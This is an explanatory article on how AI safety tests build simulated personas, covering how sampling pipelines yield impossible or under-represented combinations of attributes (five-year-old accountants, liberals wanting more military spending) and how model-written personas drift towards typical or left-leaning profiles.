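# Implausible attribute combinations in simulated personas for AI safety evaluation

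## What counts as an implausible combination of attributes?

An implausible attribute combination is a set of traits in the description of a simulated person that real people could not have together, or seldom do. Such descriptions are used in testing large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. Researchers who want to know whether a model manipulates people, treats some groups worse than others or flatters its users would ideally watch it talk with many different people. That is slow and expensive, and it may be unethical when the suspected harm is serious. Many researchers therefore have a second language model play the people. For each invented person, they write a list of attributes such as age, job, income and politics, or let a program assemble one, and the second model answers as that person. A program that fills in these lists at random will eventually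 produce a five-year-old accountant. It will also produce liberals who want a larger army, a combination found in many real people.

Few experiments have traced every step from an odd persona description to a wrong safety score. Most of the evidence covers a single step, and how to interpret it depends on which kind of oddity the study examined.

### Personas and the two roles they play

A persona is a written description of a person that a researcher gives to a language model so that the model answers or acts as that person. Chu, Pong and colleagues (2026), in *Faithful Persona Steering under Incongruity via Dual-Stream Refinement*, define it as text that conditions a model. A language model computes each next word from all the text before it, so a description at the top of a prompt shifts the probabilities of everything that follows without changing the model itself.

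Personas vary a good deal in length. The shortest version in *How Well Can LLM Agents Simulate End-User Security and Privacy Attitudes* (2026) has four lines, for sex, age, education and income. In a longer version a model first expands those four facts into a biography of 120 to 150 words, with a name, hobbies and a life goal. Xiao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *The Chameleon's Limit*, used 26 attributes, among them medical history, hobbies and personality traits, and placed the whole list in front of every task. An invented prompt of the same general form, cut down to five attributes, might look like this:

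> You are the person described below. Answer each question as this person would.
>
> Age: 41
> Sex: female
> Occupation: accountant
> Political leaning: liberal
> View on defence: the country should spend more on its military
>
> How worried are you about crime in your area? Reply with a number from 1 to 5.

Nothing in this format checks whether the lines fit together. Change the age to 5 and the prompt works just as well.

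Safety tests can use personas in two ways. In one, the researcher measures the simulated person's reactions. *How Well Do Large Language Models Capture Human Personality?* (2026) describes surveys in which models with demographic personas replace human respondents. In persuasion tests, one model tries to persuade another that is playing a person (a simulated persuadee), and the researcher records how far the persuadee's opinion moves. Moore (2026), in *A Model of Multi-turn Human Persuadability Using Probabilistic Belief Tracing*, has human or simulated targets report their beliefs over the course of a conversation, and *Ψ-Bench* (2026) uses personalised simulations for the same general purpose.

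In other tests, the simulated person is a user, and the researcher scores the model that user talks to, called the target model. *CompanionSafe* (Liao, Li and colleagues, 2026) tests AI companions this way. One model plays a user based on a card listing demographics, psychological state and social circumstances, the target model plays the companion, and a third model judges whether the companion behaved unsafely. *Measuring Opinion Bias and Sycophancy via LLM-based Persuasion* (2026) uses a simulated user with an assigned view to press an assistant. Such a test can reveal sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with or flatter a user at the expense of accuracy or its own judgement.

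Both arrangements are persona-conditioned simulations, but an implausible persona would affect them differently. A simulated persuadee who makes no sense produces a meaningless measurement. If a simulated user makes no sense, the target model faces a strange conversation, but its behaviour may still be real. In CompanionSafe, the target model never saw the user's card. It saw only its own character description and the dialogue, so a clash between two attributes could affect it only through those. These effects are inferred from how the tests work, and none of these studies was designed to measure them. *VERA-MH* (2026), a test of mental-health chatbots, warns that simulated users may reinforce stereotypes and rates the risk higher for personas who belong to several identity groups.

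### Impossible, rare and incongruous people

An impossible combination is one that no real person can have. Xiao and colleagues generated personas by sampling attributes, then removed impossible ones by hand, including married young children, veterans too young to have served and a five-year-old accountant. *Persona-Based Synthetic Data Generation Using Multi-Stage Conditioning with Large Language Models* (2025) excludes an elementary-school pupil who is also a lawyer. Sometimes every pair of attributes is possible but all three together are not. A 35-year-old man may have served fifteen years in the army, or may have taught full time for the past ten years, and an older man could have done one after the other. But a 35-year-old who had done both in that order would have had to enlist at ten.

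Whether a combination is impossible also depends on what each attribute records. *Disclosure risk assessment with Bayesian non-parametric hierarchical modelling* (2024) lists a pregnant male and a five-year-old veteran as impossible. Ruling out pregnant males is correct if the column records sex at birth, but if it records gender identity, the same rule wrongly removes pregnant transgender men.

A rare combination is one that few real people hold, for whatever reason. Rocher, Hendrickx and de Montjoye (2019), in *Estimating the success of re-identifications in incomplete datasets using generative models*, revisit the case of William Weld, a governor of Massachusetts whom a privacy researcher had identified in supposedly anonymous medical records. They estimate a 58% chance that nobody else shared his postal code, date of birth and gender. If the records had also included his number of children,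 five, a match would have had a 99.8% chance of being correct. Weld's attributes are plausible together, since a father of five in Cambridge, Massachusetts is not unusual, even though hardly anyone else has all of them.

Liu, Diab and Fried (2024), in *Evaluating Large Language Model Biases in Persona-Steered Generation*, call a persona incongruous when one of its traits makes its other traits less likely in human survey data, as with a political liberal who supports higher military spending. They used the American Trends Panel, a survey run by the Pew Research Center, to find the opinions on which liberals and conservatives, Black and white respondents, or men and women differed most. They then created incongruous personas by pairing a group with an opinion more common in the other group in the comparison. At one point they write that the trait "causes" the likelihood to drop, but comparing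 response rates shows only that the traits occur together less often.

They also dropped any opinion that fewer than 5% of a group held, to keep incongruous personas separate from self-contradictory or very rare ones. Each incongruous persona in their experiment therefore represents at least 5% of a real group. In the experiment, models were less steerable towards these personas, meaning they were less likely to express the view the persona assigns.

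Taken together, people who hold some beliefs associated with the other political side are common. Using Pew's survey of political types, Liu and colleagues calculated that 44.5% of Americans who identify as liberal or conservative hold at least one of the ten beliefs most strongly associated with the other side. Each individual mismatch could still be rare. If the beliefs were independent, a rate of just under 6% for each would be enough to reach 44.5%. But a simulated population in which every liberal holds only liberal views would leave out a large share of actual liberals.

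Both people and models can mistake an unusual combination of attributes for an impossible one. HER-32B, a model trained for role play, refused to play one of Xiao and colleagues' personas, calling the persona contradictory. Its first objection, that an accountant could not have "no education", was fair. Its second was that high neuroticism and low agreeableness might not suit a stable accounting career, but Xiao and colleagues had deliberately kept neurotic, disagreeable accountants in the set because such accountants exist.

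### Measuring incongruity with lift

Statisticians have a simple measure for how well two attributes go together, called lift. It comes from the analysis of shopping baskets, where retailers want to know which products people buy together. For attributes a and b,

lift = P(a, b) / (P(a) × P(b)).

The numerator is the share of people who have both attributes, and the denominator is the share who would have both if the attributes were independent. A lift of 1 means knowing one attribute gives no information about the other. A lift below 1 means the attributes occur together less often than expected by chance, and an impossible pair has a lift of 0.

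Take an invented population of 100 people. Thirty are liberal, forty want more military spending, and 20% of the liberals are among those forty.

| | Want more military spending | Do not | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liberal | 6 | 24 | 30 |
| Not liberal | 34 | 36 | 70 |
| Total | 40 | 60 | 100 |

The totals give the marginal distribution of each attribute, or how common each value is by itself. The four inner cells give the joint distribution, or how common each combination is. If the attributes were independent, 0.30 × 0.40 = 12% of people would be liberals who want more military spending. The actual share is 6%, so the lift is 0.5. Liberals are half as likely as people overall to hold this view, and the persona is plainly incongruous. It would also describe 18 million people in a country of 300 million.

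Liu and colleagues compare liberals with conservatives, while lift compares them with everybody, but both methods pick out the same kind of pair. In a newer definition, Chu and colleagues call a response incongruous when it has a low probability given the persona's backstory but is still that person's true view, as with a climate activist who opposes phasing out coal because she worries about the stability of the power grid. The two definitions can disagree. If 80% of a population and 60% of one group hold an opinion, the lift for that group is 0.75, so the pair is incongruous by the first definition. By the second it is expected, because most of the group holds the opinion. An opinion held by 5% of the population and 6% of the group is incongruous by the second definition but not the first. Chu and colleagues also describe incongruous views as ones that defy the model's learned expectations,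 which adds a third standard, since those expectations need not match any survey. Here "incongruous" has the meaning Liu and colleagues gave it.

One weakness of lift as a filter is that its possible range depends on how common the attributes are. *Standardizing Interestingness Measures for Association Rules* (2013) gives an example of two pairs that both have a lift of 1.95. The highest possible lift is 2 for one pair and 10 for the other, so the same value means a nearly perfect association in the first and a modest one in the second. The lowest possible lift also depends on how common the attributes are. If 90% of people have one attribute and 90% have another, at least 80% must have both, so the lift cannot fall below about 0.99 even when the attributes overlap as little as possible.

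Lift is also unreliable when counts are small. *New probabilistic interest measures for association rules* (2008) reports 50 pairs with a lift above 2 in simulated data, and concludes that lift filters out random noise poorly, especially for infrequent items. Surveys of people have the same problem. If 2% of the population has one attribute and 5% has another, unrelated one, a survey of 1,000 people should include one person with both, on average. About 37% of the time, no respondent will have both, and the estimated lift will be 0, the same as for the five-year-old accountant.

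### Why rarity alone cannot be the criterion

Rejecting any persona whose full description is too rare would not work, because most possible combinations of attributes match no one alive. Xiao and colleagues used 26 attributes. With only four possible values for each, there would be 4^26 combinations, or about 4.5 quadrillion, which is more than 500,000 for every living person.

Real attributes cluster, so some profiles are far more common than others, but even a common profile is rare once it includes many attributes. If 70% of people shared the most common value of each of the 26 attributes, and the attributes were independent, only 0.7^26 of the population, or about one person in 10,000, would be typical in every respect. Every other profile would be rarer still. Rocher and colleagues reached a similar result with real data, estimating that 15 demographic attributes would suffice to identify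 99.98% of Americans correctly. Their attributes included finely divided ones such as date of birth, which personas usually lack, so the exact percentage does not carry over to personas, but it would still be suspicious for a detailed persona to match many living people.

A rarity threshold on whole profiles would exclude nearly all of them, and more detailed profiles would be more likely to be excluded. Researchers need to look instead at smaller groups of attributes within a profile, and at whether a group's absence from the data is evidence that it is implausible.

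### Structural and sampling zeros

That second problem is familiar from population synthesis, which builds artificial populations for traffic models and similar uses. Garrido, Borysov and colleagues (2019), in *Prediction of rare feature combinations in population synthesis*, describe it using three nested sets. The largest contains every combination that the list of attributes allows. The next contains the combinations that occur in the actual population, and the smallest contains those that occur in the available survey.

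Statisticians call a combination that exists in the population but is missing from the survey a sampling zero. The survey happened not to reach anyone with that combination. An impossible combination, which no one in the population has, is a structural zero. Garrido and colleagues give the examples of small children with driving licences and unemployed people who travel to work.

Sampling zeros are common. The Danish travel survey that Garrido and colleagues used covered 156,248 people, but just four of its variables (municipality of origin, municipality of destination, income class and labour-market sector) allow more than four million combinations. Even if every respondent had had a different combination, the survey would have included less than 4% of them. Structural zeros are also common, and often make up more than 90 to 95% of the possible cells in real datasets, according to *Disclosure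 risk assessment with Bayesian non-parametric hierarchical modelling*.

The boundary between the two is less firm than the diagram suggests. "Outside the population" is a useful term only if it means that nobody *could* match the profile. Taken literally, it would also include every harmless profile that nobody happens to match, which is almost all of the 4.5 quadrillion. But Garrido and colleagues concede that some "impossible" combinations are merely very unlikely ones that the modeller has chosen to rule out, such as a child under 15 with an income, even though child actors have incomes.

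An empty cell in a survey table can mean that a combination is impossible or that the sample happened not to include it, and the survey alone can't show which. *Algebraic Bayesian analysis of contingency tables with possibly zero-probability cells* proposes a separate category for empty cells that the data leave undecided. To tell the two kinds apart, a researcher needs either a much larger sample or knowledge from outside the table, such as the legal driving age.

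Kim and Bansal (2022) note in *A Deep Generative Model for Feasible and Diverse Population Synthesis* that household travel surveys generally cover about 1 to 5% of a population. A generator that reuses only the combinations of attributes in such a survey produces no impossible people, but it leaves out real combinations that the survey missed. A generator that also creates new combinations can recover some of these, but it will produce some impossible people too, such as five-year-old accountants.

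## How do sampling pipelines produce people who could not exist?

A generator produces five-year-old accountants when its choice of occupation does not depend on its choice of age. Some pipelines for building personas ignore all dependencies of this kind, while others model many of them. The choice matters even when nobody in the result is impossible. In the invented population of 100 people above, 6% are liberals who want more military spending. Their share among the personas depends on the sampling method:

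| Method | Assumption about dependence | Liberals who want more military spending |
|---|---|---|
| List every combination once (a grid) | None exists, and all combinations matter equally | 25% |
| Draw each attribute independently, with all values equally likely | None exists | 25% |
| Draw each attribute independently, at its real frequency | None exists | 12% |
| Draw both attributes together from the joint distribution | Whatever dependence the data contain | 6% |

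### Enumerating a grid

A grid includes every combination of attributes, which suits safety tests meant to cover rare and vulnerable users as well as typical ones, but it gives a married child the same weight as a married adult.

For CompanionSafe, Liao and colleagues started from a list of 23 attributes with 170 possible values between them. These can be combined into about 6.5 × 10^17 profiles, or some 80 million for every living person. To avoid enumerating them all, they had OpenAI's GPT-4o pick the attributes and values most relevant to each of 13 categories of harm, such as manipulation or self-harm. A program then combined only the values picked for each category, which gave 39,000 candidates in total.

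GPT-4o next reviewed the candidates and rejected 18,275 of them (47%) for clear contradictions, leaving 20,725. Liao and colleagues drew 100 of the remaining candidates for each category, and GPT-4o rewrote each list of attributes as a short description addressed to "you".

The rate was probably so high partly because the profiles for all 13 categories included age and occupation. The full list has seven age bands and 24 occupations, counting "student" and "retired". In a grid that paired every age band with every occupation, one profile in seven would be a school-age child, and 23 out of 24 of those children would have an occupation other than student, which is 14% of the grid. A few of them could exist, such as a child who makes online videos, but most would be physicians, lawyers, retirees and the like. The actual grids used only a few values of each attribute, so their share could have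 been higher or lower.

### Drawing each attribute independently

Attribute grids soon become too large to list, so pipelines usually sample from them. The simplest method picks each value at random, independently of the others. This gives every pair of values an expected lift of 1, whatever its lift among real people, where lift is the pair's frequency divided by the frequency expected if the two values were independent. If the frequencies of the single attributes are right, independent sampling therefore multiplies a pair's real frequency by 1 / lift. A pair with a real lift of 0.5 appears twice as often as it does among real people, and impossible pairs appear as well.

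Xiao and colleagues sampled 2,000 profiles over their 26 attributes and excluded 856 (43%). They describe the method only as sampling attribute combinations, but the married children among the results suggest that marital status was sampled without regard to age. They also wanted unusual people, because they built the set to stress-test whether models preserve a population's diversity.

The 43% is close to CompanionSafe's 47%, but the two figures rest on different criteria, and neither is a general error rate for a sampling method. Xiao and colleagues had human annotators screen for completeness as well as consistency, and they do not report how many profiles failed on each ground. In Liao and colleagues' study, GPT-4o judged only consistency and was told to reject a candidate only if it was contradictory or almost impossible. Xiao and colleagues also used all 26 attributes in each profile,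 while Liao and colleagues used a selection.

Both figures are consistent with how quickly small chances of a clash add up as a profile gets longer. A profile with n attributes contains n(n − 1)/2 pairs, so 26 attributes form 325 pairs. If each pair had an independent 0.2% chance of clashing (an invented rate), the chance that a profile has no clash would be 0.998^325, or about 52%, and about 48% of profiles would contain at least one.

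| Attributes | Pairs | Profiles with at least one clash |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 10 | 2% |
| 10 | 45 | 9% |
| 26 | 325 | 48% |
| 50 | 1,225 | 91% |

Real clashes are not independent. A five-year-old can clash with a job, a spouse, a degree and a military record all at once, which concentrates the clashes in fewer profiles. At the same invented rate, a 26-attribute profile has 0.65 clashes on average. If every faulty profile had five clashes, only 13% of profiles would be faulty. But counting pairs misses clashes that need three attributes, like the 35-year-old with too many careers, and 26 attributes form 2,600 triples.

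### Drawing from census marginals

A more careful pipeline takes the frequency of each attribute from a census. *Persona-Based Synthetic Data Generation Using Multi-Stage Conditioning with Large Language Models* takes age, gender, job and personality type from published statistics, and relies on filters to catch implausible combinations. These statistics make each attribute realistic by itself, but they don't determine which attributes occur together. In *LLM Generated Persona is a Promise with a Catch*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) point out that census data typically come as marginal distributions, such as the share of a city's residents in each age group. They note that sampling from these distributions can produce someone who earns $500,000 a year but cannot afford health insurance.

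Suppose that 20% of a population are under 16 and 1% are accountants, all of them adults. A program that samples age and occupation independently will produce about 2,000 child accountants in a million personas. The shares of children and accountants will still match the census, so checking those totals will not reveal the error.

Many studies give little information about who their personas represent. *Whose Personae?*, a 2025 review of 63 persona studies from leading AI venues, found that 22 explicitly discussed representativeness and 27 aimed at an undifferentiated "general population". Even an explicit description can mislead. *Using AI Agents to Automate Black-Box Audits of Personalization Algorithms at Scale* (2026) describes its demographic attributes as sampled independently from real-world distributions, but it draws education according to age, gender and race, which should prevent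 most mismatches such as a ten-year-old with a doctorate.

Filtering out impossible personas after sampling does not restore the missing dependence between attributes. Suppose 20% of a population is under 16, half of all people have jobs, and no child does, so 62.5% of adults are employed. Sampling age and employment independently gives 10% children with jobs, 10% children without, 40% adults with jobs and 40% adults without. Removing the children with jobs lowers the share of children from 20% to 11% and the share of employed people from 50% to 44%, so both marginals, which were correct before filtering, are now wrong. The employment rate among adults is still 50%, below the true 62.5%.

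In *NeMo Data Designer*, a report on NVIDIA's tool for generating synthetic data, Greco, Mulepati and colleagues (2026) also warn that a dataset can be well balanced before validation and skewed after it. The tool lets users require one numerical attribute to stay above or below another during sampling. A user could, for example, keep years of work below age without discarding any personas.

### Drawing from a joint distribution

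The most direct remedy is to draw whole combinations of attributes. Some statistical agencies publish microdata, or anonymised records of individual respondents. A program that copies one respondent's age, education and occupation together keeps every dependence among them. *MetaPersona* (Ye, Li and colleagues, 2026) proposes this for personas' demographic attributes, using American Community Survey records for US populations. Li and colleagues likewise start from joint census data on age, sex, race and state.

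This prevents implausible combinations only among the attributes in the records. Li and colleagues had a language model fill in the rest, including income and occupation, so the census data did not guarantee that a persona's job suited its age.

When no single source covers every attribute, a program can combine several sources in a directed graph. Each attribute is a node, and an arrow from one attribute to another means that the second depends on the first. The program draws the attributes in an order that follows the arrows, so the probability of a complete profile is

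P(x₁, …, xₙ) = P(x₁ | parents of x₁) × … × P(xₙ | parents of xₙ),

where the parents of an attribute are the ones with arrows pointing to it. Such a graph needs far fewer numbers than a complete joint table. CompanionSafe's list has seven age bands, six levels of education and 24 occupations, which form 1,008 combinations. A graph with arrows from age to education and from education to occupation needs only 193 probabilities: seven for age, 42 for education at each age, and 144 for occupation at each level of education.

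The model is simpler because it leaves out the arrow from age to occupation. This amounts to assuming that age makes no difference to occupation among people with the same education. The model will correctly give a ten-year-old a primary education, but it will then draw the child's occupation from the distribution for everyone whose schooling stopped there, including adult farmers and builders. As a result, it will produce ten-year-old construction workers. Leaving out any arrow makes a similar assumption, which does more harm the more strongly the attributes are related.

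*MatrAIx* (2026), a project to simulate the world's population with persona agents, supplements such a graph with explicit prohibitions. Before drawing a value, its program sets the probability of incompatible values to zero. If a persona's primary language is English, for example, the program removes "none" from the possible levels of English proficiency. This guarantees that forbidden pairs never appear, but people have to identify those pairs in advance.

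### Nemotron-Personas

NVIDIA used the graph approach on a large scale to build Nemotron-Personas, a collection of ten regional persona datasets. The company uses it mainly to generate training data for its own models, but it is also used in safety tests. Greco and colleagues describe how the company APTO used the Japanese edition to simulate elderly users in red-teaming, which means deliberately trying to provoke unsafe behaviour.

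Independent sampling can produce a three-year-old surgeon who has been married for 30 years, an example Meyer and Corneil give in *Designing Nemotron-Personas*. To avoid such people, they draw demographic attributes from a probabilistic graphical model, a graph of the kind just described, with probabilities estimated from censuses, administrative records and surveys. Personality comes from a separate step, and language models then write the persona's background, hobbies and other descriptions. Greco and colleagues say the US edition's model encodes "selected joint distributions" from census tables, so it does not cover every dependence.

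NVIDIA acknowledges making independence assumptions in its description of an extended US edition, giving the example that occupation is independent of postal code once education is known. Taken literally, this would mean that high-school graduates are as likely to be commercial fishers in Nebraska as in Alaska. *Diagnosing the Demographic Distributions of LLM-Based Synthetic Persona Data* (2026) reports that the Korean edition's documentation attributes its independence assumptions to limited public data, the timeliness of those data and the practical limits of the graphical model.

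Bae (2026), in *Marginal Alignment Does Not Guarantee Joint-Distribution Fidelity*, compared the million personas of the Korean edition with official statistics. The shares of men and women matched almost exactly, and the age distribution was close. Several joint distributions did not match:

| | Personas | Reference |
|---|---|---|
| Women among plant and machine operators | 29% | 10% |
| Women among managers | 39% | 19% |
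| Education graduates in professional occupations | 40% | 83% |
| Young men on active military duty | 1% (ages 19–25) | 26–29% (ages 19–22) |

Some of these gaps are partly due to how the comparison was made. The reference for graduates is a 2018 survey of people with four-year degrees, a narrower group than the personas, and the military figure is Bae's own estimate from population and conscription counts. The occupational figures also depend on how Bae sorted more than 2,000 job titles into official classes. Under one sorting, the association between sex and occupation was weak enough to count as a failure by Bae's threshold, and under another it narrowly passed, though it was weaker than in the official data both times. *Diagnosing the Demographic Distributions of LLM-Based Synthetic Persona Data* adds that Bae used a single reference date and population definition for each comparison,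 and tested combinations that the documentation already lists as independent. The failures therefore don't show how often a randomly chosen pair of attributes would fail.

Bae also found that the dataset preserves some dependencies. First names follow the naming trends of the persona's birth year, and marital status by sex is within three percentage points of the official figures.

The personas behind each mismatch in the table could all exist. Women operate machines, and many young Korean men are not in the army on a given day. A filter that checks one persona at a time would therefore miss these mismatches, which are visible only across the population. The same holds in the US edition, where Bae found that about half of construction labourers are women, compared with about 4% in the American Community Survey. A pipeline that drew sex and occupation independently would produce roughly this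 result. However, Bae had no logs of the generation process, so the audit cannot show which step lost the association.

### Attitudes and personality

Even perfect census tables would lack much of the information a safety test needs. A test of political persuasion depends on what people believe, and a test of sycophancy may depend on how they react to disagreement. Li and colleagues note that large datasets such as the census often omit lifestyle preferences and beliefs, because they raise privacy concerns or are hard to measure. The census alone therefore cannot show how often liberals want a larger army, or whether accountants are less neurotic than other people.

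Nemotron-Personas draws scores on five personality traits, each with a mean of 50 and a standard deviation of 10. As Meyer and Corneil describe it, this step comes before the demographic one, and nothing links the scores to age, sex or occupation. *Setoka* (2026), a benchmark for personalised assistants, draws all of a user's traits jointly, using means, standard deviations and correlations from earlier studies. This preserves the relationships among the traits, but the inputs contain no information about how personality varies with age or job.

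Ye and colleagues try to supply such links from published research. They used GPT-5.2 to extract variables and their relationships from the titles and abstracts of 11,638 studies of human subjects. For a given task, such as predicting who believes false headlines, their program retrieves about 20 relevant studies and merges their findings into a graph. Arrows run from demographic attributes to psychological ones, and from those to the outcome. It keeps the psychological attributes with the most support in the literature, three in the reported tests, and assigns their values according to each persona's demographics.

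To draw several related attributes at once, it uses a Gaussian copula, a method that separates how attributes vary together from how each is distributed. The program first draws a set of correlated, normally distributed numbers u₁, u₂ and so on. It then converts each to a percentile and looks up the value at that percentile of the attribute's own distribution:

zⱼ = Fⱼ⁻¹(Φ(uⱼ)).

Φ converts the normally distributed number into a percentile, and Fⱼ⁻¹ converts that percentile into a value of attribute j. If analytical thinking and media literacy are positively correlated, a persona at the 90th percentile of one will tend to be high on the other, whatever scales the two attributes use.

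The correlations in these populations are partly a language model's estimates rather than measurements. Most abstracts report the direction of a relationship but not its strength, and in those cases Ye and colleagues had the model supply the strength. The model also supplied the general shape of each attribute's distribution.

Two human annotators checked the extraction against the full text of 100 papers. They judged 94% of the variables and 91% of the relationships to be at least partly supported, 93% of the directions to be correct, and 88% of the distribution shapes to be at least partly plausible. This check does not validate the people that the program generates from the papers.

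Ye and colleagues also tested whether the personas answer more like real people. They gave personas the demographics of actual survey respondents, added psychological attributes, and compared the simulated answers with the respondents' own. The results varied with the task:

- On telling real headlines from false ones, MetaPersona had the lowest error with all three language models tested. With GPT-5.2 the typical error was 0.270 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.310 for the best alternative, personas with demographics only.
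- On developers' attitudes to AI tools, agreement with the respondents rose from 0.073 to 0.320 with GPT-5.2, on a measure where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement.
- On whether governments should reduce income differences, the results were mixed, and with GPT-5.2 MetaPersona was not the best method on any measure.

They also checked whether correlations among real people also held among simulated personas. The correlation between analytical thinking and skill at spotting false headlines was 0.31 among respondents, 0.29 for MetaPersona, and 0.24 when a language model chose the psychological attributes and their values unaided. For education and support for redistribution, however, the real correlation was 0.04, and demographics-only personas came closer (0.11) than MetaPersona (0.12).

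These tests provide little evidence about impossible people because the demographics came from real respondents, so none of the methods could have produced a five-year-old accountant. MetaPersona also used different psychological attributes from the alternatives and related them to demographics differently. Its better scores may come from more informative attributes rather than more realistic combinations.

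## Do personas written by a language model err in the other direction?

When a language model fills in the profile itself, it rarely produces a five-year-old accountant, because a profession is an unlikely continuation of "age 5". The same tendency makes real but unusual people, such as liberals who want a larger army, less likely to appear. Most of the evidence suggests that model-written populations have too few such people, but much of it comes from overall totals or from the personas' answers to questionnaires. Few studies have counted the combinations themselves.

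### Why likely values crowd out unlikely ones

A model writes a profile one attribute at a time, and each new attribute depends on all the earlier ones. This is the graph method from the previous section with no arrows left out, so it can represent any joint distribution. If the model's probabilities matched the population's, and the program sampled from them unaltered, 20% of liberal personas would want more military spending, as 20% of liberals do in the invented population of 100 people. Unusual people become scarce when likely values appear more often in the personas than in the population, not simply because the model predicts attributes from one another.

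Even a mild preference for likely values has a large effect. Suppose a model squares every probability and rescales the results to add up to 1. The 20% becomes 0.2² / (0.2² + 0.8²), or about 6%, and the lift of the pair falls from 0.5 to about 0.17. The effect compounds as the profile gets longer. The last column below adds ten attributes and assumes that, at each one, 80% of the people who match the profile so far have the typical value.

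| How the model picks a value | Liberals who want more military spending | Personas typical on all ten attributes |
|---|---|---|
| At its real frequency | 20% | 11% |
| With squared probabilities | 6% | 55% |
| Always the likeliest value | 0% | 100% |

Current chatbots can come close to the bottom row. In *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe*, Jang, Kim and Lee (2026) told GPT-4o to answer A 70% of the time and B 30% of the time, and queried it 200 times. It answered A every time. When they asked it to describe the distribution instead, it correctly gave 70% and 30%.

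Much of the problem seems to come from post-training, the stage that turns a text predictor into an assistant. Jang and colleagues measured the gap between requested and actual distributions on a scale from 0 (identical) to 1 (no overlap). In the OLMo 2 family, the gap rose at every stage of post-training, from 0.24 to 0.44. This is possibly because the people who rate answers for training tend to favour conventional ones, even among equally correct answers, according to research reviewed in *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026). The same paper notes that a loss of variety is not inevitable, since some models produce too much variety on some datasets. Jang and colleagues used abstract targets, so applying their result to whole profiles is an inference.

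Models also add details that are not stereotypes. In *The Personalization Mirage*, Sun, Zhang and Sheng (2026) gave 12 models three facts about a user and asked for texts such as a dating profile or a description of the user's apartment. On average, 10.5% of the models' claims about the user were stereotypes, and 31.1% had no basis. The task was to personalise an assistant's output, but a model writing a persona has to fill in similar missing details.

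Invented details can still repeat across personas. *Synonymix* (2026) reports that several model-written life stories contained the same fluorescent lamp and the same kitchen floor, and that deliberately sampling less probable stories did not remove the similarity. *How Well Do Large Language Models Capture Human Personality?* compared models' numerical representations of different personas and found that richly described personas from two large collections were closer together than personas with only an age and a gender. This is weaker evidence than a count of attributes would be, because long texts in a shared style may have similar representations even when the people they describe differ.

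### A million personas and three elections

Li and colleagues, whose person earning $500,000 without affordable health insurance illustrated the danger of relying on marginals, also tested what happens when a model supplies the missing attributes. They used six openly available models to write about a million personas, in four tiers with increasing amounts of model-written content:

| Tier | What the model adds to the census attributes |
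|---|---|
| Meta | Nothing |
| Objective | Facts such as income, education and marital status, mostly chosen from fixed options |
| Subjective | Also personality, political views and religion, mostly in its own words |
| Descriptive | A free-form portrait of the person |

Li and colleagues then had models answer as these personas in simulated US presidential elections and on more than 500 opinion questions. In one simulation of the 2024 election, Llama 3.1 70B both wrote the personas and voted as them. As the amount of model-written content increased, the results moved further left and away from reality, until the Democrats won every state. Donald Trump actually won 31 states. Simulations of 2016 and 2020 drifted the same way, even though those results were probably in the models' training data. The drift also persisted when one model wrote the personas and another voted as them.

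A preference for typical people cannot fully explain that map. If a model gave each state's residents their most typical politics, Wyoming would vote Republican by an even larger margin than it does. One party winning every state means the marginal distribution has also shifted, with too many left-leaning personas overall. Li and colleagues also found that the descriptions became more positive in tone as the models wrote more of them.

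A follow-up, Li and Yao's *Evaluating the Effectiveness of Persona Simulation in Opinion Prediction with GPT-4.1* (2026), shows both errors. GPT-4.1 voted as 1,000 personas per tier from each of nine states in Li and colleagues' dataset. With census attributes only, it picked the right winner in eight states. With the objective tier, which Llama 3.1 70B had extended, it picked the right winner in five, and the Democratic share rose in all nine.

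The eight winners were correct, but the vote shares contained a large error. In California, 98.2% of the census-only personas voted for Kamala Harris and none for Trump, whereas the real shares were 58.7% and 38.5%. Li and colleagues' agreement score would reflect this error. The score is one minus the Wasserstein distance, which measures how many answers would have to move, and how far, to turn one distribution into the other. A perfect match scores 1. About 39.5% of the Californian votes would have to move, so the score is about 0.6 if all the options count as equally far apart.

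The Californian personas contained nothing written by a model, so that error arose when GPT-4.1 voted. The source of the extra Democratic votes in the objective tier is less clear. Llama may have made too many of the personas graduates, or GPT-4.1 may have read too much into accurate details, and Li and Yao leave both possibilities open. Researchers could distinguish between them by taking the added incomes and degrees from real people of the same age, sex, race and state.

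Demographics are a weak guide to a person's vote. Li and Yao gave GPT-4.1 the recorded attributes of 2,882 real voters, and it predicted their votes correctly 61% of the time. A simple statistical model was right 65% of the time, and guessing Harris every time would have been right 53% of the time. A persona writer that treats demographics as near-certain evidence of political views will therefore leave out many real voters.

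### Demographics inferred from personality

Amidei, Ferreira and colleagues (2026), in *The Personality Trap*, reversed the direction of inference. They gave five older models 826 completed personality questionnaires and asked each model to invent a matching person, including eight attributes such as age, gender, race and political orientation. The questionnaire has 24 yes-or-no questions on extraversion, neuroticism, psychoticism (roughly, aggressive and antisocial tendencies) and the wish to look good. The models disagreed widely about who had filled it in:

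| Model | Female | Non-binary | White | Conservative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 91% | 0.1% | 89% | 0% |
| GPT-4o | 26% | 29% | 99% | 0.1% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 88% | 3% | 62% | 0.6% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 22% | 0.02% | 99% | 43% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0% | 0% | 100% | 33% |

There is no correct answer to compare these figures with, because GPT-4o simulated the questionnaire answers, playing a group modelled on university students, 79% of them women. But 91% women and 100% men cannot both be right for the same answers. What counts as typical evidently depends on the model and need not match what is common in any population. Across the models, however, the personas were mostly in their late twenties or early thirties, usually lived in large American cities, and were never Muslim or Jewish.

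Amidei and colleagues then changed the answers to give every person the highest possible psychoticism score, leaving the other traits as they were. The share of non-binary personas rose from 29% to 89% with GPT-4o and from 3% to 97% with Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The share of LGBTQ+ personas rose to 94% and 99% respectively. Both shares barely changed with GPT-3.5 and Llama 3.2 3B. Amidei and colleagues know of no research that links psychoticism to LGBTQ+ identity, and warn that the models may be treating these groups as pathological.

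Another possible explanation is the wording of the questionnaire. The models saw the individual answers, including those to psychoticism questions about whether marriage is old-fashioned and whether it is better to follow society's rules. A model may have associated being non-binary with rejecting marriage and convention, but not with aggression. That would still be a stereotype, and it would have the same effect on the population, from which unconventional heterosexual men and women almost disappear. Testing this would require changing the questions one at a time.

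### Searching for the missing people

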